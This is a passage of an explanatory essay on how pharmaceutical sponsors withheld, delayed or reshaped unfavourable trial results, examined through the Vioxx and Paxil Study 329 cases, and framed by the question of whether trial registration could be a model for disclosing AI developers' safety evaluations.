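# How drug companies withheld unfavourable trial results, and whether trial registration is a model for AI safety evaluations

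## How drug trials are run and how results go missing

A clinical trial is an experiment that tests a medical treatment on people. Companies pay for most of the influential ones. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues, 2023) examined the 600 most cited trials of that period and found that companies helped fund 409 of them, including 303 that had no other funding. The company that pays usually controls the data, and some companies have used that control to hide, delay or misreport unfavourable results. Scandals over the painkiller Vioxx and over Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant Paxil in teenagers, helped bring about laws that require companies to enter trials in a public register and post the results there.

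AI developers are in a similar position today. They run many of the safety evaluations that test whether their own models are dangerous, and they largely decide what to publish about them. Whether the medical remedy would work for AI depends on what went wrong in medicine, which is hard to follow without knowing how a trial runs.

### One trial from protocol to article

Suppose a company has a new diabetes pill and wants to test it on 2,000 patients in several dozen hospitals. The company is the trial's sponsor, which means it starts the trial, takes responsibility for it and usually controls its data. Universities and public agencies can also be sponsors. The doctors who run the trial at each hospital are the investigators.

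The sponsor begins with a written plan, called the protocol. Under the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), an international standard for running trials, the protocol should cover who may enter, what dose they take, how many patients the trial needs, how statisticians will analyse the results and when the trial may stop early. It should also name the primary outcome, which is the main test of whether the treatment works, and the secondary outcomes, which are the other measurements. Here the primary outcome might be the fall in long-term blood sugar after six months (say 1.0 point on the pill against 0.4 without it), and a secondary outcome might be weight loss (2 kg against 1 kg). An ethics committee must approve the protocol before the first patient joins.

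Researchers then assign patients at random to the new pill or a comparator. This randomisation is meant to make the two groups alike in everything except the treatment. The comparator may be a placebo, which is a dummy pill with no active ingredient, or an active comparator, which is a drug already in use. The choice matters because a pill that lowers blood sugar by 1.0 point beats a placebo that lowers it by 0.4, but has no advantage over an older drug that also lowers it by 1.0. The World Medical Association's statement of research ethics, the *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024), permits a placebo in place of a proven treatment only for compelling methodological reasons, and only if patients run no added risk of serious or irreversible harm.

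In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the investigators know who is taking which treatment, so their hopes and expectations cannot bias what they report. The hospitals keep the source records, such as medical notes and laboratory results. Investigators copy the data the protocol requires onto case report forms and send these to the sponsor under a code number, which only the hospital can link to a patient's name. Once the last patient has finished and staff have resolved any queries, the sponsor closes the database to further edits, a step called the data lock. No one should reveal which group received which treatment or run the planned analysis until after the data lock.

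By this stage the data are mostly in the sponsor's hands, or in those of a contract research organisation, a firm that the sponsor hires. Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche (2012), in *Sponsors’ participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials*, compared the protocols and articles of 69 company trials that *The Lancet* published in 2008 and 2009, and counted who did which job:

| Job | Sponsor or hired firm alone | Jointly with academics | Academics alone | Unclear or contradictory |
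|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the hospitals' forms | 49 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Entering the data | 52 | 0 | 1 | 16 |
| Storing the data | 44 | 0 | 1 | 24 |
| Analysing the data | 40 | 11 | 2 | 16 |

The table somewhat overstates company control because it leaves out 12 company-funded trials that looked independent, which Lundh and colleagues counted separately. Eight of those 12 still showed signs of the sponsor's influence, such as a right to stop the trial or review the manuscript. Outside analysts seem to have a larger role in recent prominent trials. In Siena and colleagues' sample, 303 trials were funded only by companies, and company analysts worked without outsiders in 113 of them.

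Finally, the sponsor writes up the trial twice. A clinical study report goes to the drug regulator when the company applies for approval, and an article goes to a medical journal, usually with academic investigators among its authors. These academics are often not free to publish as they please. Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues (2021), in *Are investigators’ access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*, used freedom of information requests to get documents for 42 trials with company involvement that Danish ethics committees had approved in 2012 and 2013. In 29 of the 32 trials with a company as main sponsor, the documents restricted the investigators' right to publish. In 21 of the 42 trials, the sponsor could delay publication, and in 13 the investigators had to comply with the sponsor's comments. Kasenda and colleagues (2016), in *Agreements between Industry and Academia on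 Publication Rights*, found that 74% of the publication agreements in an older set of protocols were not mentioned in the resulting articles.

### Relative risk and meta-analysis

Suppose that 30 of the 1,000 patients on the diabetes pill have a heart attack, against 20 of the 1,000 on placebo. That is one extra heart attack for every hundred patients, and a relative risk of 1.5 (3% divided by 2%). With so few heart attacks, this difference could easily be due to chance, so statisticians also report a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data. Here it runs from 0.86 to 2.62. The range includes 1, which would mean no difference, so we can't tell from this trial whether the pill causes heart attacks.

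A meta-analysis combines several trials and gives more weight to those with more information. Combining three trials with exactly these counts gives the same relative risk of 1.5, but the interval narrows to between 1.09 and 2.07, which excludes 1. A doctor who has seen only one trial could reasonably attribute the difference to chance, but the company holding all three could not.

### Two audiences

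Regulators read a trial's study report, while practising doctors read the journal article. A study report can exceed a thousand pages and the corresponding article may run to ten, a hundredfold compression according to *Index of the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine industry clinical study programmes*.

*Completeness of Reporting of Patient-Relevant Clinical Trial Outcomes* (Wieseler, Wolfram and colleagues, 2013) compared full company reports with public sources for 101 trials, mostly of antidepressants and diabetes drugs. The researchers work at IQWiG, the German institute that assesses treatments for the country's public health insurance. For 1,080 outcomes that matter to patients, they checked whether each source gave enough detail to use in a meta-analysis. The company reports did so for 86% of outcomes, while journal articles and public registry entries together did so for 39%. For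 deaths the figures were 100% and 53%, and for side effects of special concern they were 84% and 27%. Fifteen of the trials had no public record.

Some of this is to be expected when a trial has to fit into ten pages, but lack of space does not explain leaving out a death count, which takes up one line. The sample also contains only trials whose reports the manufacturers had agreed to hand over. Even when a regulator has seen everything before approving a drug, the public may not see it all, because the regulator may keep part of its file confidential. After the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) turned down the painkiller valdecoxib for acute pain, some of the information about the trials was removed from the agency's website on confidentiality grounds, according to *Reporting bias in medical research* (McGauran, Wieseler and colleagues, 2010).

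### The forms of withholding

The simplest way to withhold a trial's results is never to publish them. McGauran and colleagues found reporting bias in research on 40 conditions, and many of their cases involved manufacturers or regulators holding data back. One was "Study 15" of the antipsychotic quetiapine, in which patients stopped treatment at high rates and gained significant weight. The study was never published, and in 1999 the manufacturer, AstraZeneca, presented data at medical meetings indicating that the drug helped psychotic patients lose weight. Another case was the antidepressant reboxetine. At least 4,600 patients had taken part in 16 trials, but IQWiG could analyse data on only about 1,600 of them because Pfizer refused to supply the rest. After bad publicity, Pfizer supplied most of the study reports, and IQWiG changed its conclusion from "no statement possible" to "no benefit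 proven".

A sponsor can also publish late. *Systematic Review of the Empirical Evidence of Study Publication Bias* (Dwan, Gamble and colleagues, 2013) reports one comparison in which studies with positive results took a median of 4.8 years to be published and studies with negative results took 8.0 years. In another, researchers submitted positive trials a median of 1 year after completion and negative trials after 1.6 years, which means that much of the delay came before any journal had the manuscript. A third comparison, of 53 trials, found no difference. A delay of a few years can cover much of the period in which a patented drug earns the most.

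Outcome switching, which is harder for a reader to notice, occurs when an article reports different outcomes from those in the protocol, or promotes a secondary outcome to primary, without saying so. If a drug does nothing and researchers measure twenty unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one crosses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Naming one primary outcome beforehand keeps the risk at 5%, but the risk rises again if researchers choose the outcome afterwards. McGauran and colleagues cite comparisons of protocols with articles in which 40% to 60% had added, dropped or changed a primary outcome. Some of those changes may have been honest, but a reader without the protocol cannot tell which.

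Sponsors may also cut off or leave out data. They may stop counting side effects on a convenient date, or analyse only the patients who kept to the treatment, which excludes people who quit because it made them ill. Lundh and colleagues point to heart attacks missing from reports of a large Vioxx trial and of a trial of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone.

Relabelling keeps an adverse event in the tables under a name that conceals it. In company trials, the sponsor or its contractor generally sorts what doctors write on the forms into standard categories. In trials of the antidepressants known as SSRIs, suicidal thoughts and acts were recorded under "emotional lability", "hospital admission" or "lack of effect"; Study 329 is the best-known instance. An academic co-author who sees only the finished tables is unlikely to notice.

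In the last form, a sponsor runs a set of trials and publishes only the favourable ones, so no single article needs to be misleading. Suppose four equally large trials of an antidepressant find advantages over placebo of 3, 2, 0 and −1 points, an average of 1 point. If the sponsor publishes only the first two, the published average is 2.5, though both articles may be accurate. The epilepsy drug gabapentin (Neurontin) comes close to this pattern. In *Implementation of a publication strategy in the context of reporting biases*, Vedula and colleagues (2012) examined internal documents on 21 company trials of the drug for migraine, bipolar disorder and pain. Eight were never published, including all six on nociceptive pain, the kind that comes from tissue injury. All three migraine trials failed on their primary outcome, but one was published in full, apparently with a redefined outcome and a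 positive result in a subgroup. Vedula and colleagues had reviewed the documents in preparation for a lawsuit over the drug, so they were not disinterested, but the count of missing articles does not depend on their judgement.

### Fraud, and ordinary neglect

None of these practices requires fabricating data. When a company withholds results, true records still exist in the sponsor's database, the regulator's file or the hospital's notes, and access to them can correct the public account. Relabelling is the closest of these practices to fraud, but even then the doctor's original words usually survive. If the data are fabricated, a new analysis will reproduce the false result. Registers and reporting deadlines are remedies for withholding and do little against fabrication.

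Studies also go unpublished for reasons other than concealment. *Why Are Medical and Health-Related Studies Not Being Published?* (Song, Loke and Hooper, 2014) collected 54 surveys that asked investigators why their studies had not been published. The most common reason was lack of time or low priority, at a median of 33% of unpublished studies. Unimportant or negative results accounted for 12%, and trouble with a sponsor or funder for 9%. The 9% figure comes from only four surveys, and half of the 54 dealt with conference abstracts, so the surveys are a poor guide to what happens inside companies. University trials with no product to protect also go unpublished. *From registration to publication* examined 168 Dutch academic trials and found that 23% had not reached a journal by October 2016.

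Results left unpublished through neglect can mislead doctors as badly as results withheld on purpose, because busy researchers tend to write up exciting results first. An unpublished trial therefore doesn't prove by itself that a company meant to hide the result. Proving intent requires the company's internal documents, or a pattern of missing results too lopsided for neglect to explain.

### The case for disclosure and the reasons for secrecy

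The ethical argument against hiding results starts with trial participants, who accept risk and inconvenience partly to help others. A hidden result defeats that purpose, and few participants can know it might happen. In the study by Paludan-Müller and colleagues, none of the 30 trials with publication restrictions mentioned them in its consent documents. Hidden results can also harm patients outside the trial, whose doctors prescribe on the evidence they can see, and future volunteers, who may take a drug that has already failed in an unpublished trial.

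The World Medical Association says researchers must register every study before recruiting the first participant and publish negative and inconclusive results as well as positive ones. This requirement is not legally binding, but regulators now use similar language. In a notice from the FDA (2026), Commissioner Marty Makary accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results "far too often" and said they had an ethical duty to publish results regardless of the effect on their share price.

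Sponsors have three main replies. The first is commercial confidentiality, because a full report may show a rival, at no cost, which doses and patient groups are worth pursuing. Public bodies accept this up to a point. NICE, which advises the health service in England, may receive data marked "commercial in confidence", whereas IQWiG publishes everything it relies on. The argument has some force while a drug is in development but is much weaker once patients are taking the drug, and it hardly justifies withholding a count of how many patients got better and how many were harmed.

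Individual medical records raise serious privacy concerns because they can identify a person even without a name, especially if the disease is rare. These concerns do not justify withholding group totals. Many sponsors promise to share anonymised records, but Siena and colleagues found that data were already available to others for only one of the 303 trials funded solely by companies.

The remaining reply, that journals do not want negative results, has little support. A study of 745 manuscripts submitted to the journal *JAMA* found no significant difference in acceptance rates between positive and negative findings. In the surveys that Song and colleagues collected, rejection explained a median of 6% of unpublished studies, while authors had never submitted 85%. Fear of rejection was a more common reason than rejection itself, at 12%, and authors may have had some reason to fear it, since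 few leading journals explicitly invited sound studies regardless of their results. But sponsors can post their results in a public register without an editor's consent.

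## Vioxx: what Merck's documents and later trials showed

Merck sold the painkiller rofecoxib under the name Vioxx. The FDA approved it in May 1999, and Merck withdrew it in September 2004 after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. By then, US pharmacists had dispensed more than 100 million prescriptions. Thousands of patients sued, and their lawyers obtained memos, draft articles and raw trial data that outsiders seldom see. Researchers can therefore compare what Merck knew at a given date with what it told doctors and regulators.

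Vioxx (rofecoxib) was meant to be easier on the stomach than older painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen. Those drugs block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 reduces pain and inflammation, but blocking COX-1 weakens the stomach's lining and can cause ulcers and bleeding. Vioxx blocks only COX-2.

### The VIGOR trial

Merck tested the stomach claim in a trial called VIGOR (Vioxx Gastrointestinal Outcomes Research). *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000) reported the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The investigators randomly assigned 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis, at 301 centres in 22 countries, to rofecoxib or naproxen. The rofecoxib dose was 50 mg a day, twice the maximum the FDA had approved for long-term use. The primary outcome was ulcers, bleeding and other serious trouble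 in the upper digestive tract. Over a median of nine months, 56 patients on rofecoxib had such an event, compared with 121 on naproxen.

The heart results favoured naproxen. Seventeen patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, against four on naproxen, although the trial had excluded anyone with a heart attack in the previous year. Instead of these counts, the article gave percentages (0.4% and 0.1%) and a relative risk of 0.2, the risk on naproxen divided by the risk on rofecoxib. For stomach events, the ratio was the risk on rofecoxib divided by the risk on naproxen. Berman (2021), in *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration*, could find no good reason for the switch. Readers had to invert the ratio to see how much higher the heart attack risk was on rofecoxib, about four times that on naproxen. Still, the heart attacks were in the article's abstract, and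 Merck had announced preliminary results in March 2000, so the basic finding was public.

### The three missing heart attacks

Three more patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks that the article left out. In December 2005 the journal's editors published an expression of concern, which is a public notice that an article may be unreliable, short of withdrawing it. In it, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005), in *Expression of Concern*, worked out the figures with and without the three cases. They used person-years, where one person-year is one patient followed for one year. The rates in this table follow from their counts:

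| | Heart attacks | Person-years | Rate per 100 person-years | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the three: rofecoxib | 17 | 2,315 | 0.73 | 4.25 (1.39 to 17.37) |
| Without the three: naproxen | 4 | 2,316 | 0.17 | |
| With the three: rofecoxib | 20 | 2,698 | 0.74 | 5.00 (1.68 to 20.13) |
| With the three: naproxen | 4 | 2,699 | 0.15 | |

The heart attack rate on rofecoxib hardly changes with the longer count. The relative risk rises from 4.25 to 5.00 because that count adds 383 person-years to each group, and nobody on naproxen had a heart attack in that time. Thomas Schnitzer, a VIGOR author who did not work for Merck, argued in Pharmaceutical Executive's *Thought Leader* (2006) that four and five times the risk are essentially the same. He was right on this point, because the two intervals overlap so much.

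The omission did more to obscure who was at risk. The article reported that 4% of the patients had heart conditions for which they should have been taking aspirin, and that the difference in heart attacks among the other patients was not significant. All three missing cases were among those other patients. Including them changes that group's count from 9 against 4 to 12 against 4, and its relative risk from 2.25 to 3.00. The confidence interval (0.91 to 12.78) still just includes 1, so the article could still have called the difference not significant, but the result would have been much less reassuring to a patient with no history of heart disease.

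Merck had a serious defence. Merck (2005) said that the three cases came after a cut-off date set in advance, that it had disclosed them to the FDA in 2000, and that it had presented them at a public FDA advisory committee meeting in February 2001. Setting a cut-off in advance is good practice because it prevents researchers from stopping the count when the numbers look best. Ted Mayer, a lawyer for Merck, added in a published response to the BMJ's *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* (2007) that the editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine* had admitted under oath to knowing of the later cases since August 2001. The journal's editors raised their concerns publicly only after lawyers had sought their testimony. They also had reputations to protect, since the journal, according to Berman, had sold 929,000 reprints of the article, mostly to Merck.

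The disclosures of 2000 and 2001 are a good answer to the charge that Merck hid the three heart attacks from the regulator, but they do not explain why the article omitted the heart attacks. The plaintiffs' lawyers had obtained a memo dated 5 July 2000 showing that at least two of the authors knew of the cases by then, two weeks before they submitted their first revision and more than four months before publication. The cut-off date for the main analysis would not have stopped the authors from adding a sentence about later events. Gregory Curfman, one of the journal's editors, told CBS News that authors routinely update articles in the weeks before publication.

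VIGOR's two cut-off dates are a bigger difficulty for Merck. Stomach events, on which rofecoxib did well, were counted for longer than heart events. Schnitzer said that the trial's independent safety board had chosen the earlier date and that the gap was about two weeks. In March 2006 the editors reaffirmed their concern and said instead that Merck had chosen the heart cut-off shortly before the trial ended, had set it a month before the stomach cut-off, and had told neither the journal nor the academic authors. The person-years fit the editors' version better. Some 4,000 patients can add at most about 155 person-years in two weeks, and the longer stomach count added 383. Schnitzer himself said that the authors outside Merck did not learn of the extra heart attacks until six months after publication.

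The editors also reported that someone had deleted data on heart problems from the manuscript two days before its first submission in May 2000. Schnitzer replied that the deleted table was empty. Curfman told HealthDay that the deleted material included the numbers of heart attacks and deaths (*New England Journal Charges Merck Deleted Vioxx Study Data*). This charge is weaker than the one based on the memo because the two sides disagree about what the table held.

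### Did naproxen protect the heart?

The VIGOR paper suggested that patients on rofecoxib had more heart attacks only because naproxen had protected the comparison group. Naproxen, like aspirin, makes blood platelets less likely to clump into clots. Rofecoxib lacks this effect, so on this explanation it had left patients at their normal risk.

Because VIGOR had no placebo group, it could not show whether rofecoxib caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. Patients had about 0.74 heart attacks per 100 person-years on rofecoxib and 0.15 on naproxen, but nobody knew what their rate would have been on neither drug. If it would have been 0.74, rofecoxib had no effect on the risk and naproxen prevented 80% of heart attacks. If it would have been 0.15, naproxen had no effect and rofecoxib multiplied the risk by five. At 0.30, naproxen halved the risk and rofecoxib multiplied it by about two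 and a half. VIGOR's results fit all three possibilities equally well. A placebo group would have shown this rate, but it would have left people with painful arthritis untreated for months.

Some experts outside Merck found the naproxen explanation plausible. At the FDA committee meeting in February 2001, the cardiologist Steven Nissen said the data suggested "at least in part" a protective effect from naproxen. Shari Targum, who reviewed the heart data for the FDA, objected that no placebo-controlled trial of naproxen supported this. The effect would also have had to be far larger than aspirin's usually is. Naproxen was safer for the heart either way, so the explanation made little difference to a patient choosing between the two drugs.

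Later studies reached different conclusions about whether naproxen protects the heart. A meta-analysis by Peter Jüni and colleagues, summarised in AAFP's *Tips from Other Journals*, found no significant protection. A study of older Americans on Medicare, described in HealthDay's *Study Confirms Rofecoxib Increases Cardiovascular Events*, found that naproxen lowered the rate of heart attacks and similar events and that rofecoxib raised it. Naproxen may therefore explain some of the gap in VIGOR. Testing whether it explained the whole gap required comparing rofecoxib with a placebo, and Merck already had some evidence of that kind from trials in people with memory problems.

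### Deaths in the Alzheimer's trials

Merck hoped that rofecoxib might prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease, and ran three placebo-controlled trials to find out. *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease* (Psaty and Kronmal, 2008) compared Merck's internal analyses of deaths in two of these trials with the figures it gave to the FDA and to journals. Trial 091 enrolled 692 people with Alzheimer's, and trial 078 enrolled 1,457 people with milder impairment. Merck stopped the third trial early and never published its details.

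Deaths can be counted in two main ways. An on-treatment analysis counts only those that occur while patients are taking the drug or shortly afterwards. An intention-to-treat analysis counts every death in the group to which a patient was assigned, including deaths among people who had stopped taking the pills. In April 2001 a Merck statistician used the second method and found that patients on rofecoxib were dying at about three times the rate of those on placebo (a ratio of 2.99, with an interval from 1.55 to 5.77). In July Merck sent the FDA different counts:

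| Trial | Merck's internal count, April 2001 (rofecoxib v placebo) | Count sent to the FDA, July 2001 (rofecoxib v placebo) |
|---|---|---|
| 091 | 13 v 3, up to 14 days after the one-year trial | 14 v 8, up to three months after the trial |
| 078 | 21 v 9, on or off the drug | 15 v 9, on the drug or within 14 days of stopping |
| Both | 34 v 12 | 29 v 17 |

Each group had about 1,070 patients. For trial 091, the count sent to the FDA covered a longer period than Merck's internal count, which added one death on rofecoxib and five on placebo. For trial 078, it covered a shorter period, which removed six deaths on rofecoxib and none on placebo. Both changes narrowed the gap in deaths between rofecoxib and placebo. Merck told the FDA that its review of the deaths did not identify a specific increased risk.

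An on-treatment count is legitimate, and Psaty and Kronmal accept that it can be the better method if a drug does harm only while people are taking it. But Merck's slides for an internal meeting in November 2001 pooled all three trials and showed a significant excess of deaths by either method. The risk of death was 2.43 times as high in the on-treatment count and 2.56 times as high by intention to treat.

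Even the figures Merck had sent worried the FDA, which asked in December 2001 whether the safety board and ethics committees overseeing trial 078 knew about the excess deaths in trial 091. Merck replied that the differences were small and "most consistent with chance fluctuations". Trial 078 had no safety board, and Merck had not given the data to the ethics committees because it did not believe there was a safety problem. In 2002 Merck asked participants to consent to a longer trial. Over roughly two more years, another 20 people died on rofecoxib and 12 on placebo.

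The FDA received the intention-to-treat figures in 2003. The article on trial 091 came out in 2004 and described nine deaths on rofecoxib and two on placebo as "non-drug related". The deaths reported in the 2005 article on trial 078 add up to 41 on rofecoxib and 20 on placebo, but the article included no statistical test of the difference. Both articles called the drug well tolerated. When Richard Kronmal reanalysed the complete data from the two trials, he found 57 deaths on rofecoxib and 29 on placebo, including 21 and 6 from heart disease.

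Kronmal had worked as a paid expert for patients suing Merck, while Bruce Psaty had taken no part in the lawsuits. KFF Health News' *Many Vioxx Studies Were Written by Merck Employees, Paid Consultants* reports that a lawyer for Merck told reporters the company had rebutted these allegations in court, and that Merck pointed out it did later give the FDA the revised death figures. Even so, Merck had the less favourable analysis for about two years before the FDA did. Merck's staff may have believed that the deaths were due to chance, but an outside safety board could have judged independently whether they were.

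### Marketing, authorship and the ADVANTAGE trial

Merck's documents also show how the company presented the heart risk to doctors. *The Marketing of Vioxx to Physicians* (Waxman, 2005), a memo from the Democratic congressman Henry Waxman to colleagues, describes more than 20,000 pages that a congressional committee obtained from Merck. According to the memo, Merck had more than 3,000 representatives promoting Vioxx face to face. After VIGOR, it told them to show doctors a "Cardiovascular Card" suggesting that Vioxx was 8 to 11 times safer than other anti-inflammatory drugs. The card left out VIGOR and used older data that the FDA considered unsuitable for judging safety. One bulletin about the card gave death rates from heart disease and stroke of 0.1 on Vioxx, 0.8 on rival painkillers and 0 on placebo, so even on Merck's own figures patients did slightly better on placebo than on Vioxx.

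In February 2001 the FDA's advisory committee voted that doctors should be told about VIGOR's heart findings. Merck then instructed its representatives not to bring up the committee or the trial, and to answer questions with "I cannot discuss the study with you." US law limits what sales staff may say about findings that are not on a drug's approved label, which may explain some of the silence, but not why the representatives were handing out a card with a favourable claim about Vioxx and the heart. In April 2002 the FDA and Merck agreed on a label that mentioned the VIGOR findings.

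Some of the articles doctors read also began inside Merck. Guest authorship means naming an author who did little of the work, which can make a company's article look independent. In 16 of 20 papers on Vioxx trials, the first draft listed a Merck employee as lead author and the published version listed an outside academic, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Merck Manipulated the Science about the Drug Vioxx* (2017). One draft had "External author?" in place of a name. Merck's lawyer said that the academics had helped to draft and review the papers published under their names. Their contributions probably varied, and the names on a first draft don't show how much each person did later.

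Jeffrey Lisse was the first author of the paper on ADVANTAGE, a trial that compared Vioxx with naproxen. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* quotes him as saying that Merck "designed the trial, paid for the trial, ran the trial" and wrote the initial paper before sending it to him to edit. When asked about a patient's death that Merck staff had debated among themselves, he said he had relied on the heart data Merck gave him.

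Hill, Ross and colleagues (2008), in *The ADVANTAGE seeding trial*, used internal Merck documents to argue that the trial's main purpose was to sell Vioxx. A seeding trial appears to address a scientific question but exists mainly to get doctors used to prescribing a product. According to NEJM Clinician's summary of the findings, Merck's marketing division designed ADVANTAGE and handled its data, and the company concealed that role from the participants, the investigators and the ethics committees. After the FDA approved Vioxx, Merck tracked how often the participating doctors prescribed it. Jonathan Edelman, a Merck research executive, told the trade magazine MM&M that the objectives were scientific and that Hill and colleagues had relied on a limited selection of documents. A trial can serve both science and marketing, but patients who volunteer for research and ethics committees would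 want to know that a marketing department is running it.

### APPROVe and the withdrawal

The trial that led Merck to withdraw Vioxx, called APPROVe, tested whether the drug prevented bowel polyps. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005) reported its cardiovascular results in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*. The investigators assigned 2,586 people who had already had polyps removed to take either 25 mg of rofecoxib (Vioxx) a day or a placebo for three years. The participants did not need long-term painkillers, so half of them could take a placebo without being left in pain. An outside committee that did not know who was taking which reviewed the possible heart attacks, strokes and other clots.

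The committee confirmed such events in 46 patients on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo, or 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 patient-years. The relative risk was 1.92 (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11). Naproxen could not explain this difference because nobody in the trial was assigned to take it. A high dose could not explain it either, since the rofecoxib patients took half the VIGOR dose. The trial's safety board and steering committee recommended stopping the trial about two months early, and Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide on 30 September 2004.

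Bresalier and colleagues also reported that the extra risk appeared only after 18 months of treatment, which would have reassured anyone who had taken Vioxx for a short time. The journal corrected the article in 2006 because the article had misdescribed the statistical test behind that claim. The journal's statistical consultant wrote that "one could not conclude from the data" that a shorter course was safe (NEJM Clinician, 2006).

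Could anyone have detected the danger sooner? Joseph Ross and colleagues, whose 2009 study is the subject of MDedge's *Was Rofecoxib CV Risk Evident in 2001?*, pooled 30 placebo-controlled trials of rofecoxib and calculated what the combined data would have shown at successive dates. They counted deaths from any cause together with heart attacks, strokes and other clots:

| Data available by | Relative risk on rofecoxib | 95% interval |
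|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | 2.18 | 0.93 to 5.81 |
| June 2001 | 1.35 | 1.00 to 1.96 |
| April 2002 | 1.39 | 1.07 to 1.80 |
| September 2004 | 1.43 | 1.16 to 1.76 |

Ross and colleagues concluded that the risk was detectable by June 2001, more than three years before the withdrawal. Only Merck could have done the full calculation at the time, because six of the trials had never been published. Those six included 36% of the patients in placebo-controlled trials before APPROVe.

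Merck said the analysis used flawed methods, and all of its authors had consulted for people suing the company. The June 2001 result is borderline. Testing at successive dates also makes a chance finding more likely, so crossing the usual threshold for statistical significance once is weak evidence. By April 2002 the evidence was firmer. The case for a dedicated study of heart risk was already strong in 2001, when Merck had this pooled signal, the VIGOR result and its own count of deaths in the Alzheimer's trials.

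### Estimates of harm, and the settlements

Nobody knows how many people Vioxx harmed. Waxman's memo cites an estimate that between 88,000 and 140,000 Americans may have had heart attacks, strokes or other serious complications because of it. Estimates of deaths vary even more. David Graham, an FDA safety official, told the Senate in 2004 that as many as 55,000 people had died prematurely, while *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* gives about 100,000 heart attacks and 10,000 deaths.

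Researchers cannot directly count the heart attacks Vioxx caused, because they look like any others. They have to estimate the total by multiplying the extra risk by the number of people who took the drug and how long they took it, so small changes in the extra risk make a large difference. APPROVe's central result implies about 7,200 additional events per million patient-years. With the placebo rate held fixed, its confidence interval implies a range of about 1,500 to 16,500. Real patients also differed from APPROVe's volunteers in age, dose and health. Deaths are even harder to estimate, because ten patients died in each group of the trial. Given how many people took the drug, the harm was very probably large, but no single estimate is very reliable.

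In November 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American injury claims, without admitting fault. In November 2011 it agreed to pay a further $950 million to end a government investigation, and to plead guilty to a misdemeanour for promoting Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved that use. The civil part of the deal covered allegations, which Merck did not admit, that its representatives had misled doctors about the drug's heart safety. So neither settlement produced a court ruling on whether the company had deliberately concealed trial results.

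### What litigation documents can prove

Litigation documents are most useful when they show who had what information by what date. The memo of July 2000 and the mortality analysis of April 2001 do this. Merck could dispute what they meant, but further documents would not change the fact that it had the numbers by those dates. Raw trial data are even stronger evidence, because another statistician can repeat the calculation.

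Motive is much harder to establish. Lawyers choose the pages that help their case from a far larger collection, and the researchers who write about those pages are often on the same side. All four people who wrote the BMJ article had been consultants to the plaintiffs' lawyers, and Mayer said that one of them and his assistants would receive roughly $300,000 for their work. A blunt email may express one employee's opinion that colleagues later rejected. Merck's complaint about selective quotation is therefore reasonable, but the company had the rest of the documents and could have published any that gave a different picture.

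Mayer also pointed out that by early 2007 Merck had won more than two-thirds of the cases that juries had decided. This is weaker evidence in Merck's favour than it seems, because a jury had to consider whether Vioxx caused one person's illness, and a plaintiff could lose on that point even if Merck had misreported its trials.

The Vioxx files also cannot show how common such conduct is. People sue over drugs that appear to have hurt them, so the companies whose files become public are not a fair sample. Waxman's committee had no comparable documents from other manufacturers, and he said he could not tell whether Merck was better or worse than its rivals. Psaty told ABC7 New York that he thought seeding trials were "at some level" standard practice but came to light only through lawsuits. He may be right, but testing that would require a sample of trials chosen without regard to whether something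 had gone wrong.

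## Paxil Study 329: the company files and the reanalysis

Outsiders have had fuller access to Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant Paxil in teenagers, than to Merck's Vioxx files, which they know mainly through pages that lawyers and their experts selected. This is because Paxil's manufacturer eventually opened the study report and the patients' records to researchers. A 2001 journal article on the trial described the drug as effective and generally well tolerated. In 2015 a second team reanalysed the data and concluded that the drug was ineffective and unsafe. Both teams had the same depression scores, but they disagreed about which outcomes should count and what to call a patient's suicidal behaviour.

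Paxil is the American brand name of paroxetine, an SSRI antidepressant. The trial's sponsor, SmithKline Beecham, merged with a rival in 2000 to form GlaxoSmithKline (GSK).

### The trial and its planned outcomes

Between April 1994 and March 1997, investigators at 12 psychiatric centres in the United States and Canada enrolled 275 adolescents aged 12 to 18 with major depression. They excluded anyone who had a definite suicide plan or had attempted suicide during the current episode. For eight weeks, 93 patients took paroxetine, 95 took the older antidepressant imipramine, and 87 took a placebo. All of them also had weekly supportive psychotherapy. The trial was double-blind. Patients who improved could continue for another six months.

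The main measure was the Hamilton depression scale, on which a clinician scores a patient's symptoms from 0 to 52. The protocol's two primary outcomes were the fall in the total score over the eight weeks and the proportion of patients who responded, meaning that their score fell by at least half or ended at 8 or below. The six secondary outcomes included the clinician's overall impression and measures of how the patients functioned and saw themselves. The designers considered a 4-point advantage over placebo large enough to matter to patients, and planned to enrol enough patients to detect it.

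*Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reported the results according to this plan. Scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on placebo (P = 0.20). If the three treatments were equally good, differences at least this large would occur by chance about one time in five. The response rates were 67%, 59% and 55%, and these differences could also easily be due to chance (P = 0.27). No secondary outcome in the protocol showed a significant difference either.

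Paroxetine's advantage over placebo was 1.6 points, less than half of what the designers had hoped for. The 95% confidence interval was roughly −0.7 to 3.9. The data are consistent with a small benefit or none, but not with the 4 points that would have mattered to patients.

### How the article reached a favourable conclusion

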